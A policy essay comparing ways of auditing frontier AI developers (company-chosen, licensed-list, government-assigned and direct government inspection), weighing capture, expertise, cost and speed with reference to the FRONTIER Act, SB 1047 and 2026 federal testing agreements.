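A government can let companies choose any auditor, make them choose from a licensed list, assign an auditor to each company, or send its own inspectors.

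| Method | Capture | Expertise | Cost | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company chooses freely | High risk, since the auditor wants the next contract | The company can hire the best experts or the least curious | Low for the state | Months |
| Company chooses from a licensed list | Lower risk if officials check the auditors' work | Officials can exclude the incompetent, but may also exclude newcomers | Adds the cost of licensing | A year or more |
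| Government assigns | Auditors don't need to please the developer, but may try to please the official | Hard to match specialists to companies if there are few auditors | Adds the cost of licensing and collecting fees | A year or more |
| Government inspects | No client to please, but more exposed to politics | May know secrets about weapons, but can't match industry pay | High for the state unless companies pay | Fast with existing staff, slow to expand |

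Suppose there are only two auditors, and a company has broken its rules in ten places. One auditor would find two of the breaches and the other would find eight. A company that wants an easy audit picks the first, so the regulator hears about two breaches. Requiring the company to choose from a list of licensed auditors doesn't change this if both are licensed. Assigning an auditor at random would reveal five breaches on average. If officials checked the auditors' work and removed the first from the list, the regulator would hear about eight, even if the company still chose its auditor.

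Checking auditors therefore matters at least as much as choosing them. Gujarat's reform changed how auditors were chosen, checked and paid, and false readings fell sharply. The FRONTIER Act would allow checks on auditors but let developers choose them. SB 1047 briefly included compulsory state accreditation of auditors, but legislators dropped that requirement.

Licensing also creates a new target for lobbying. A few very rich developers would have a strong interest in which firms the Under Secretary approved. The Secretary of Commerce, whose department also promotes American business, would appoint the Under Secretary. California's commission would be harder to capture because the governor and the two houses of the legislature would share the appointments, but it would probably be slower to license a new auditor or remove a bad one.

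Direct inspection avoids the commercial problem, and the federal government already does some of it. In May 2026, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced agreements to test companies' models before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June, Trump signed an order asking companies for a month's access to advanced models before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that an earlier draft had asked for 90 days.

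These are voluntary tests of models, so they would not show whether a company had followed its own rules. They also illustrate the political risks. The centre's previous director reportedly lost the job after four days. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the White House finished the testing framework the June order called for but refused to disclose its contents or who had seen it. Outsiders can hardly judge whether inspectors are too lenient without knowing what the inspectors check.

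For an industry with so few companies, the best arrangement is probably for officials to assign licensed auditors and pay them from a common fund, with government testers repeating some of the auditors' measurements. Anthropic has proposed a similar funding arrangement, using government or pooled money so that evaluators don't depend on any one company. Setting this up would take at least as long as the FRONTIER Act's licensing scheme. Until then, letting each company choose its own auditor, with the auditor's name and the scope of the work made public, would be better than no audit.
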